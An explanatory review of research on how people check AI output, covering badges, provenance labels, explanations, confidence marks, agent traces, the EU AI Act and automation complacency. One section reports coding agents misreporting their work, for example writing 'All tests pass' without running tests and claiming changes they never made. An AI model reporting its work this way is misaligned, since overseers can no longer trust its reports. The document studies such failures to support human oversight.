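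A badge would have to catch most errors before it could reasonably replace a quick check. Suppose again that one claim in 20 is wrong, and that a badge marks all the sound claims and half of the wrong ones as verified. About one in 39 marked claims is then wrong. With the earlier figures, checking a marked claim saves about 1.2 minutes of later work on average, so a half-minute check is still worthwhile. The badge would have to catch about four errors in five before the analyst could skip these checks without expecting to lose time.

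People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same signal. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues would use a chatbot's confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another assumed that a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer, so she would not need to. A badge could therefore prompt some readers to check an answer and discourage others from checking it.

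Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users: 947 said they sometimes verified chatbot answers, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Few asked the chatbot how confident it was. These are self-reports, but Yazan and colleagues' browsing records also show that people often look beyond the answer and its links.

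In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues tested *factuality indicators*, signals meant to help readers judge whether an answer is true. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence mark, source icons, source icons and a sentence about confidence, or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

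The experiment mainly measured ratings such as perceived accuracy and trust, so it does not show whether indicators lead people to check more or less. A direct test would include badges that are sometimes wrong and record whether people open the passages behind them. Zhang and colleagues note that readers may stop reading the text and only look for a green bar, and they suggest that interfaces could sometimes require a manual check.

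### Labels of origin

Some labels describe where content came from rather than whether it is true. Content credentials, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a digitally signed record to a file such as a photograph. The record can state what device or program created the file and how it was edited. The signature lets software detect later changes to the file or the record.

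A valid credential on the bus briefing might show that a particular AI system generated it on Monday and that nobody has changed it since, but claim 7 would still be wrong. A missing credential does not show that content is false, because many programs do not add credentials and others remove them.

Readers may treat a label that only states a text's origin as a sign of its accuracy. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants rated invented texts 1.2 points lower with the "Made with AI" banner than without it, and one said the banner seemed like a warning. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI labels also made people doubt true news headlines, but their own participants rated accurate texts higher with the banner (6.70) than without it (5.78). A banner that applies to the whole briefing cannot help the analyst tell claim 7 from the 11 sound claims.

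## Explanations, visible reasoning and confidence marks

An AI system can also comment on individual claims, such as claim 7, whereas a banner applies to the whole briefing. The system can give reasons for a claim, show the reasoning behind it or mark its confidence in it. Each of these can help the analyst decide what to check, or persuade her that checking is unnecessary.

### Explanations increase agreement with wrong answers too

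In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, the paragraph of supporting detail that chatbots usually add, and some included three source links. Every participant saw each combination of right or wrong answer, explanation or none, and links or none once.

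| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, they agreed with wrong answers about as often as when they saw the answer alone.

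Explanations also made people less likely to write a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 per cent of people wrote one when they saw only the answer, compared with 28 per cent when they also saw an explanation.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. At Theta's accuracy of 50 per cent, people answered 52.6 per cent of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with both. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer about 69 per cent correctly with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. They would still accept more of the AI's wrong answers with both, which matters to an analyst who is accountable for even one bad claim in a briefing.

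Sources reduced overreliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. They still answered wrongly 63 per cent of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

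Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. Because there were only three contradictory explanations, something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

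### Evidence without a verdict

Theta explained its own answers. If an analyst instead used a second AI tool to check claim 7, how much of that tool's work should she see? Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this question at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, as part of research on *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI systems.

Their fact-checking tool splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. The researchers tested it on sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the tool was least confident. Its verdicts on those sentences were right only 60.5 per cent of the time.

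The researchers divided people recruited online into ten groups averaging 72 members. One group worked without the tool, and the others saw different parts of its output. Only showing the search results and quotations, without the tool's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved average accuracy. People who saw this display judged 73.3 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 69.3 per cent for people without the tool.

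When the tool's verdict was right, people who saw only the evidence were correct 79.3 per cent of the time, against 71.3 per cent for people working alone. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0 per cent of the time, against 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. (The figures for people working alone do not quite fit together. The last two imply an average of about 67 per cent, so the overall gain could be nearer six points than four.)

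People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were more accurate still when the verdict was right, reaching 86 per cent. But when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people working alone. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this, even though the tool's confidence was low in all these cases. A wrong verdict shown with only a confidence score also reduced accuracy, while a wrong verdict on its own did not clearly do so.

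Another group saw two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts. Seeing both neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the reasoning.

In this study, overreliance means doing worse with the tool than without it, so people can miss the tool's mistakes without overrelying on it. People who saw only the evidence misjudged 36 per cent of the sentences the tool got wrong.

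The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working alone judged 82.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence reduced it. A department that tested such a tool on new staff might therefore need to retest it a few months later.

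*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites both studies for the view that interfaces work better when they present evidence rather than conclusions. Both studies support this view, but they used short factual questions or single sentences, which one good web page may be enough to check.

### Scoring how well a justification exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues call the property that Theta's explanations lacked *error verifiability*: the degree to which a justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. To measure it, they first ask readers to judge each answer without its justification. This produces four groups: wrong answers that readers accepted (false positives, FP), wrong answers they rejected (true negatives, TN), right answers they rejected (false negatives, FN) and right answers they accepted (true positives, TP). The readers then judge the answers with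 the justifications. The score is the average of their accuracy in the four groups:

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>) / 4

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. Without justifications, a reader rejects five of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones, so 85 of her judgements are correct. With justifications, she accepts all 90 right answers but rejects only four of the wrong ones, all of which she had rejected before, so 94 of her judgements are correct. Her accuracy in the four groups is 0, 0.8, 1 and 1, which averages to a score of 0.7. A reader who accepted everything would score 0.5.

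In this example, the reader catches fewer errors with justifications than without them. This is visible in the figures for the separate groups, but not in her overall accuracy or the score. Zhu and colleagues used such figures to track a small model, Tulu 3.1, during training. On school arithmetic problems, the figure for wrong answers that had already fooled the reader fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after the developers trained the model to produce responses that people prefer. The researchers suggest that this training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and therefore more convincing.

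Rewording the justifications of three small models did not reliably help. Numbered steps, a formal style and simpler language each lowered every model's score on the arithmetic problems. A method called *reflect-and-rephrase*, which adds to the justification any disagreement with the model's other attempts, raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083 on two sets of mathematics problems but did not reliably help with factual questions.

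For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and add a note to any it flagged as doubtful (*oracle-rephrase*) helped more, raising scores by 0.026 to 0.086. Readers may simply have believed the notes, so the improvement depends on how well the stronger model checks facts.

The readers in these tests were language models, so the study included 19 students to check whether people judge similarly. Each student judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without justifications and eight with them. Their accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent without justifications to 80.9 per cent with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications did harm. On the answers with justifications, agreement between the models and the students was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models are therefore a rough substitute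 for readers who are good at mathematics, and a less certain one for office workers checking a report.

### Why displayed reasoning may not be the real reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and some interfaces display them. These steps, called a *chain of thought*, can affect the answer because the model bases each new word partly on the words before it. But they are not a record of the model's internal calculations, and they may omit something that decided the answer, such as a figure the model learned in training. A system may also hide the steps and show the user a separate justification.

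A model can easily argue for an answer it did not reach. To prepare Theta's explanations, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It gave a paragraph of reasons each time, and nine of the 12 paragraphs for wrong answers contained no contradiction. None of these paragraphs could be a faithful account of how the model chose its answer, because the researchers had chosen the answer for it.

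Users often assume that the reasons an AI gives are faithful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them believed its responses showed, at least partly, how it had reached its answers, some because the responses proceeded step by step and others because they cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

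Reasoning can help someone check an answer even if it isn't faithful, as Fok and Weld's maze path showed. Suppose the system writes that a diesel bus in the trial cost 50,000 a year to maintain and an electric one 35,000. The analyst can look up both figures and confirm that the electric bus cost 30 per cent less to maintain, even if the system copied the percentage first and added the arithmetic afterwards.

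Faithfulness matters if she wants to understand the system, for example to learn why it left out the trial's limits and whether it will do so again next month. A plausible but invented explanation could then lead her to fix the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues point out that users cannot reliably judge faithfulness without access to the model's internals, and that developers also find it extremely difficult.

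Zhu and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, as evidence that a model's justifications may not reflect its reasoning. But they also cite a 2026 paper in which Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. Explanations can therefore contain some information about a model, but Zhu and colleagues note that this does not make its answers easier to verify.

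### What a confidence mark can tell a reader

Confidence marks are *calibrated* if they match how often the system is right. Of 100 claims marked "80 per cent confident", about 80 should be correct.

Calibrated confidence marks can still be useless for finding errors. If one claim in 20 is wrong, a system that marks every claim "95 per cent confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its marks don't distinguish the wrong claims from the right ones. To help people choose which claims to check, the marks also have to be lower on wrong claims than on right ones.

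A system can estimate its confidence in several ways. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking tool 50 times on each sentence and used the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict as the confidence estimate, which was fairly well calibrated. Other systems prompt the model for a percentage, or use the probabilities it assigned to the words in its output.

None of these methods compares the claim with its source, so they can assign high confidence to a false claim. If the model misreads the trial in the same way on every run, the runs will all agree. Word probabilities also depend on how predictable the wording is. A true claim may score low because the model splits the probability between "cut" and "reduced". The model may also give "30 per cent" a high probability because it copied the figure from a passage about something narrower, even though that passage doesn't support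 the claim.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether confidence measures could help readers spot errors. They ranked a model's justifications by confidence and hedged the wording of the least confident ones. If confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones, readers should have done best when only some of the justifications were hedged. In most cases, they did best when all or none were, and the improvement was usually below 0.02 on the researchers' scale.

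### Marks on answers, reasoning steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares marks on whole answers with finer ones. The researchers gave 192 people with no medical occupation eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. There were four groups of 48:

- The first saw no marks.
- The second saw one bar showing how uncertain the model said it was about the whole answer.
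- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The fourth saw words shaded according to how improbable the model had found them.

Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it, and software logged both. People who saw the diagram checked less than people who saw no marks. They opened links on 31.8 per cent of questions, against 55.7 per cent, and searched the web on 24.7 per cent, against 34.2 per cent. The paper gives different figures for link clicks elsewhere, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The single bar and the shaded words made no clear difference to how often people checked.

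The diagram may have helped people decide which answers to check. Those who saw it searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34 per cent of questions) as when it was right (16 per cent). People who saw no marks showed no clear difference. Perhaps the diagram gave people enough information to judge some answers without leaving the page, but they were still relying on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty.

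By contrast, people who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73.0 per cent of questions) than people who saw no marks (67.4 per cent). The researchers found no sign that this increase was limited to questions the AI answered correctly.

None of the marks made people more accurate. The group without marks got 65.7 per cent of questions right and the groups with marks got between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance. The study cannot show that the changes in behaviour were caused only by how fine-grained the marks were, because the bar, the diagram and the shading also looked different and used different estimates of uncertainty.

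### Choosing what to check with a limited budget

People in that experiment could check as much as they liked, but *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limited its participants to five checks. Eighteen regular users of language models reviewed long AI-written texts, such as biographies and explanations of historical events, before handing them to an imaginary teammate. Each person reviewed one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

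U-Lens marks words, sentences, passages and relations between facts, and lists them in order of priority. Opening an item shows what might be wrong and suggests ways to check it, such as searching the web or asking another model. For most items, the priority comes from signals recorded while the model was writing. The researchers trained the scoring on 7,059 labelled examples. The simpler display used the same scoring method for its labels.

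| Average | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Correct judgements on checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it is less certain that it helped them reach the right verdict. The researchers did not report how many errors remained in the finished texts. They also excluded texts with almost no errors, so a marked item was more likely to be wrong than in a mostly accurate briefing.

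Participants found the marks most useful when they showed what specifically was in doubt. One said of the simpler labels, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Thirteen of the 18 said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Participants chose its main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply following its advice.

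The marks also led some people to neglect the rest of the text. One participant said there was "no way" they would check an error in an unmarked sentence, and another admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems that U-Lens had missed.

The harm from this neglect depends on how many errors go unmarked. Suppose 20 briefings contain 240 claims, 12 of them wrong, and a system marks 24 claims, including eight of the wrong ones. One in three marked claims is wrong, compared with one in 54 unmarked claims. If a check catches four errors in five and each caught error saves an hour, checking a marked claim saves 16 minutes on average and checking an unmarked one saves just under a minute. The analyst should therefore check the marked claims even if each one takes six minutes of searching through a PDF. She should also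 check the unmarked ones if source links cut each check to half a minute. If she checks only the marked claims, four errors will reach the head of department unchecked.

Claim 7 could easily be one of the four, because the figure was in the model's input and there was little to lower its confidence. No mark can flag the missing finding on battery replacement, because the briefing has no sentence about it to highlight.

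## Records of what the system did and who can read them

A trace may show why the bus briefing never mentions battery replacement. Suppose an agent wrote the briefing in 400 tool calls, one of which failed to load the fourth report. The analyst will learn this only if the system recorded the failure and she has the time and permission to look for it.

### What a trace has to hold

Someone who wasn't there should be able to work out from the trace how the result came about. For the briefing, the trace needs at least the following records.

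| Record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their versions | The request; the second edition of a report | Did the system read the edition the analyst is checking? |
| Model and settings | Model version, standing instructions | Could the same fault affect other briefings? |
| Tool calls and results | "Open report 4", then an error message | What did the system try, and what came back? |
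| Changes | Claim 7 before and after each edit | When did the limits of the trial drop out? |
| Approvals | The analyst's approval of an outline | What had she seen when she agreed? |
| Times | The minute of each step | What did the system know when it acted? |
| Identities | The accounts of the analyst and the agent | Who or what made each change? |

The trace also has to keep the text the model wrote at each step, since it may write something different if given the same input again.

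*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, shows what people can determine from a good record. Two of its authors reviewed the same ten cases, using the original error, the conversation, the tool calls and results, and the policy the agent had to follow. They answered six questions per case, such as whether the user had agreed to a correction and whether the agent's statements matched the tool results. They judged each action by what the agent knew at the time and could answer "Unsure" if the record was insufficient. They agreed on all 60 answers. Outside reviewers might find the cases harder, but even the authors would have struggled to judge the agent's conduct without the policy.

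### The chain behind one figure

The W3C's PROV standard describes the history of a result in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a report or a sentence. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. In PROV, an *agent* is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so the term covers people and organisations as well as software. The figure in claim 7 might have this history:

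| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | PROV agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the trial | Maintenance bills for electric and diesel buses | Second report | Research institute |
| Searching | Analyst's request, second report | Passage about the trial | AI system |
| Taking notes | Passage about the trial | Note: "Electric buses: maintenance −30%" | AI system |
| Drafting | Note | Claim 7 | AI system, acting for the analyst |
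| Signing | Draft briefing | Signed briefing | Analyst |

The analyst could trace claim 7 back to the note and then to the passage, where she would find that the passage mentions new buses on flat routes and the note doesn't. The system made its mistake when it took notes, then drafted the claim accurately from the note. If claim 7 linked straight to the report, she could still see the mismatch and correct the sentence, but she wouldn't see the note, which would stay in the system's files and might supply the same claim next month.

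In *The Interface Is Downstream*, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) found a gap like this in Alicia, a personal agent he had built. Alicia wrote that courage requires vulnerability and cited his note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. It had taken the claim from an essay it had written earlier, which attributed it to the note, and had not opened the note itself. The note contained nothing about courage.

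A reviewer then examined 33 of Alicia's citations and classed 20 as skipping an intermediate text in this way. In 16 of these, the intermediate text had supplied the whole claim. These figures come from one person's archive and one reviewer, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere. Ouilhet Olmos proposes recording, for each claim, which text supplied it, who wrote that text, which source it credits and whether the system opened that source.

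### The cost of reading everything

At 15 seconds a step, reading 400 tool calls takes 100 minutes. By the earlier estimates, that would cut the time AI saves on the briefing from about two and a half hours to 49 minutes. Unchecked errors in the claims waste far less time, 36 minutes on average, so reading the whole trace makes sense only when a mistake would be unusually serious.

She would learn little from most of the entries. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs of web-search agents. Only 25 per cent of the steps helped show how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were mostly page loads, repeated attempts and dead ends. If the same share held for the briefing, about 100 calls would matter, and reading them would take 25 minutes. But someone would have to pick them out first, and the study's labelling took about 20 hours, or roughly a minute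 per step.

The HANSEL software makes this selection automatically. It opens the relevant web pages with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, which an ordinary link may lose. In a technical test, it found 86 per cent of the relevant pages, and 80 per cent of the pages it selected were relevant. In a study with 14 people, people spent less time on the tasks they completed correctly when they used it.

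A selection like this can hide an omission. The researchers did not count failed attempts and blocked pages as evidence, because these had not contributed to the answer. Under that rule, the selection would leave out the failed attempt to load the fourth report.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets a different goal for such software, which is to pick out the decisions a user should confirm and show each with the least evidence needed to judge it. For example, an agent might delete saved data while tidying up, although the user wanted to keep it. The test cases come from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision, and the software has to identify that decision without seeing the objection.

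### What each view hides

An interface can also show the same run in a different form.

| View | What it makes easy | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Looking up the exact wording of a call or result | The few important entries among hundreds |
| Summary | Getting the gist in a minute | Omitted steps, and whether the steps it describes took place |
| Before-and-after view | Seeing what changed in a file | What the system read, and why it made the change |
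| Checkpoint | Returning to an earlier state and trying something else | Effects outside the saved state |
| Searchable timeline | Finding a known item, a failure or a slow step | Steps the system never took, and anything the reader doesn't think to look for |

Even a raw log records only what each tool reported, which may differ from what happened. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a tool for debugging coding agents, describes an agent that tried to change some code and received a success message, although a bug had stopped the change from taking effect. A before-and-after view of the code made this easy to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web agent to order food. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the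 browser contained two.

Checkpoints let people test an explanation by changing an instruction and running the agent again from that point. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave eight people half an hour to correct a failed run this way, and two succeeded. Several of the others couldn't tell whether their edits had made a difference, partly because a model's responses can vary from run to run. In a preliminary test, six people read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit, and they described the errors equally well with and without the reset feature. A reset also cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

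### How well people find errors in traces

Two other teams built displays that are easier to skim. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) combines a timeline of an agent's activities with a feed that separates its reasoning from its tool calls and their results. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) drew a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with errors in red. The table compares these and two other new displays with earlier ones.

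| Study | People | Old and new display | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Step-by-step trace; trace linked to a checklist | 233 s → 221 s per answer | 73% → 77% |
| *AgentStepper* | 12 | Log files; step-by-step view with code changes | Limit of 12 minutes per bug | 17% → 60% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Existing dashboard; timeline and activity feed | 145 s → 90 s per question | 80% → 93% |
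| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Terminal log; branching diagram | 100 s → 44 s per question | 76% → 95% |

The last three studies found large gains, but their participants had specific questions to answer or knew that something had gone wrong. In the *AgentStepper* study, people had to identify the bug that had made an agent fail. They found it in 6 of 10 attempts with the new tool and in 2 of 12 with log files. On 14 questions about another run, the tool made little difference, with median scores of 67 and 64 per cent. Zhao and colleagues asked about details such as how long a step took or which files an agent produced, and told participants where to look. Part of the gain in accuracy in their study comes from one very low score with the old dashboard.

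An analyst checking a finished briefing has a harder job because she doesn't know whether it contains an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people in that position by asking each participant to judge eight answers from a web agent, four of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer. A new display listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant steps.

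When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They were also more confident in those mistakes with the new display (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's account, so they also appeared beside requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met.

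In an earlier study with different displays, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the process and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the two displays came with different questions. A reasonable process can still include a bad step, as happened when the researchers had people use the agent to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the runs it could not find the child's price and estimated one instead, and only three of the six people noticed.

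### The agent's own report

Agents usually end a task with a report of what they did, which may be all the user reads. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs of real coding sessions. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so most reports had to leave a lot out.

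Some reports also contained claims that nothing in the log supported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no command to do so.

When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to match the plan more closely than the work. An agent that planned to read four bus reports but loaded only three might write that it had reviewed all four. Omitted actions were also a weak warning sign that a developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where this happened left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than reports from other sessions.

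A second model may miss too many unsupported claims to check the report reliably. The researchers used one to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The human coder found 63 unsupported, but the model had judged 37 of those to be supported. The sample contained only difficult claims, so these figures don't show how often reports in general are wrong.

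The researchers suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it. For example, the claim "All tests pass" would link to the test results, and the interface would flag it if no tests had run. This should suit the 12 developers Yan and colleagues interviewed, who doubted the summaries agents wrote of their own work and preferred records of observable actions.

### A separate route to the originals

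If the agent misreads a table in the second report, its notes, summary and explanation may all repeat the mistake. A reviewer who compares them will find that they agree, and she will almost never catch the error, however long she reads, unless she can open the report itself. She also needs to be able to search it herself, because the agent may have chosen only passages that fit its reading.

An engineer working with the journalists in the study by Lin and colleagues wrote a keyword search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain" in the police records. The search cut review time to a seventh, but it returned many irrelevant passages and missed some relevant ones.

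Often the reviewer cannot reach the original source. The agent may have read a paywalled report through a subscription that the analyst doesn't have, or searched personnel files that she isn't allowed to open. A web page may have changed since the agent visited it. The model's reasoning may be unavailable too. Only 11.5 per cent of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and the entries were so short that they were probably summaries. An ordinary user could not have traced the citation in Alicia's case to its real source. Ouilhet Olmos could because he had built the system and owned the files.

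An organisation may have good reasons to restrict or delete these records. A full trace contains much of what the agent read, which may include medical details, passwords or confidential bids from bus manufacturers. Anyone who stole it would get material from several protected sources at once. Keeping it for years also means holding personal data long after anyone needs the briefing.

Storing the text costs little by comparison. In tests by Yan and colleagues, an agent without their additions used about 1.46 million tokens (words or parts of words) of input per coding task, about 98 per cent of which repeated earlier input. At roughly four characters per token, the full input is about 6 megabytes and the new text about 0.1 megabytes. Screenshots and copies of documents take up much more space.

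To reduce the risk, the department could let the analyst open the sources and tool results for her own briefing and restrict the complete trace to a few trained staff. It could store a digital fingerprint of each report, a short code calculated from the file, instead of a copy. The analyst could use the fingerprint to confirm that she has the same edition, but she would still have to obtain the report. If the department removes personal details from the trace, it should mark the gaps so that nobody concludes from a missing entry that a step never happened. It should also keep the trace where the agent cannot alter it.

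Some sources will have to stay closed to the analyst. When a claim depends on one of them, she can pass it to a colleague who has access or leave it unresolved. If she signs anyway, her signature adds no independent check of the agent's account.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires record-keeping and oversight for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system that ranks applicants for bus-driving jobs would normally be high-risk, but one that drafts briefings about buses probably would not. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work.

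Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must include specific details, such as when each use started and ended and who verified the result. For most other high-risk systems, the article defines the purpose of the logs but not the specific fields they must contain.

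Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

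Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other European or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that gives a reviewer responsibility but no power to reject an output, as in Woods's double bind, would have trouble meeting that requirement.

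None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Cobalt, says the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines that companies need are still being developed.

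The five articles do not expressly entitle a reviewer to see the original material behind an output. One could argue that they imply this right, since a reviewer cannot interpret a ranking properly without the application forms, but regulators cannot enforce that interpretation until the duties apply. The minimum retention period may also be too short. If an applicant learns after a year that the system ranked her last, the employer might no longer have the log.

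## Why people and organisations stop checking

Complete records and accurate source links help only if the analyst opens them. She may stop because the AI system has improved so much that checking no longer saves time. This lowers the *audit rate*, the share of outputs or claims that someone checks. Or she may keep opening the links but read them less carefully, which lowers the *detection rate*, the share of errors that people catch among the outputs they review. A department that only counts signed briefings won't notice either change.

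### When stopping is reasonable

Under the earlier decision rule, checking a claim in the bus briefing saves 2.4 minutes of later work on average if one claim in 20 is wrong. Suppose a new version of the AI system gets only one claim in 100 wrong. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.48 minutes, slightly less than the half-minute it takes with a source link. If the analyst only wants to save time, she should stop checking.

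| | Old system, every claim checked | New system, no claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in 100 briefings | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong claims the analyst catches | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong claims that reach the head of department | 12 | 12 |
| Checking time per briefing | 6 minutes | None |

The head of department receives as many wrong claims as before, so the only benefit of the better system is that the analyst saves six minutes per briefing. If the analyst had kept checking, only two or three wrong claims in 100 briefings would have got through. That might be what the head of department expected when she paid for the new version.

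Even at the new error rate, the half-minute check is worthwhile if catching an error saves more than about 63 minutes. Claim 7 would easily meet that threshold if the department were about to buy buses because of it. The analyst therefore has reason to skip minor claims, but someone who has got out of the habit of opening links may skip claim 7 too.

She may also stop too early because she bears only 15 of the 60 minutes lost to an error in the earlier example. The half-minute check stops saving her time on average once fewer than one claim in 24 is wrong, but it keeps saving the department time until the rate falls to about one in 96.

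Her estimate of the error rate may also be wrong. Even with the old system, she would find no errors in about three briefings out of five, and about one analyst in 12 would find none in five briefings in a row. Such a run could easily persuade someone that the system had become reliable. Once she stops checking, she loses her main way of noticing if the error rate goes back up, for example because the supplier has changed the model.

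### Missing errors because they are rare

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants had automated most of the control work and left operators to watch for problems. People find it hard to stay attentive to a machine that seldom fails. The operators also did less of the work themselves, so they got less of the practice they needed to judge whether the machine was doing it properly.

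Researchers call this inattention *automation complacency*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An analyst who checks a briefing between meetings may therefore do worse than a volunteer in an experiment who has nothing else to do.

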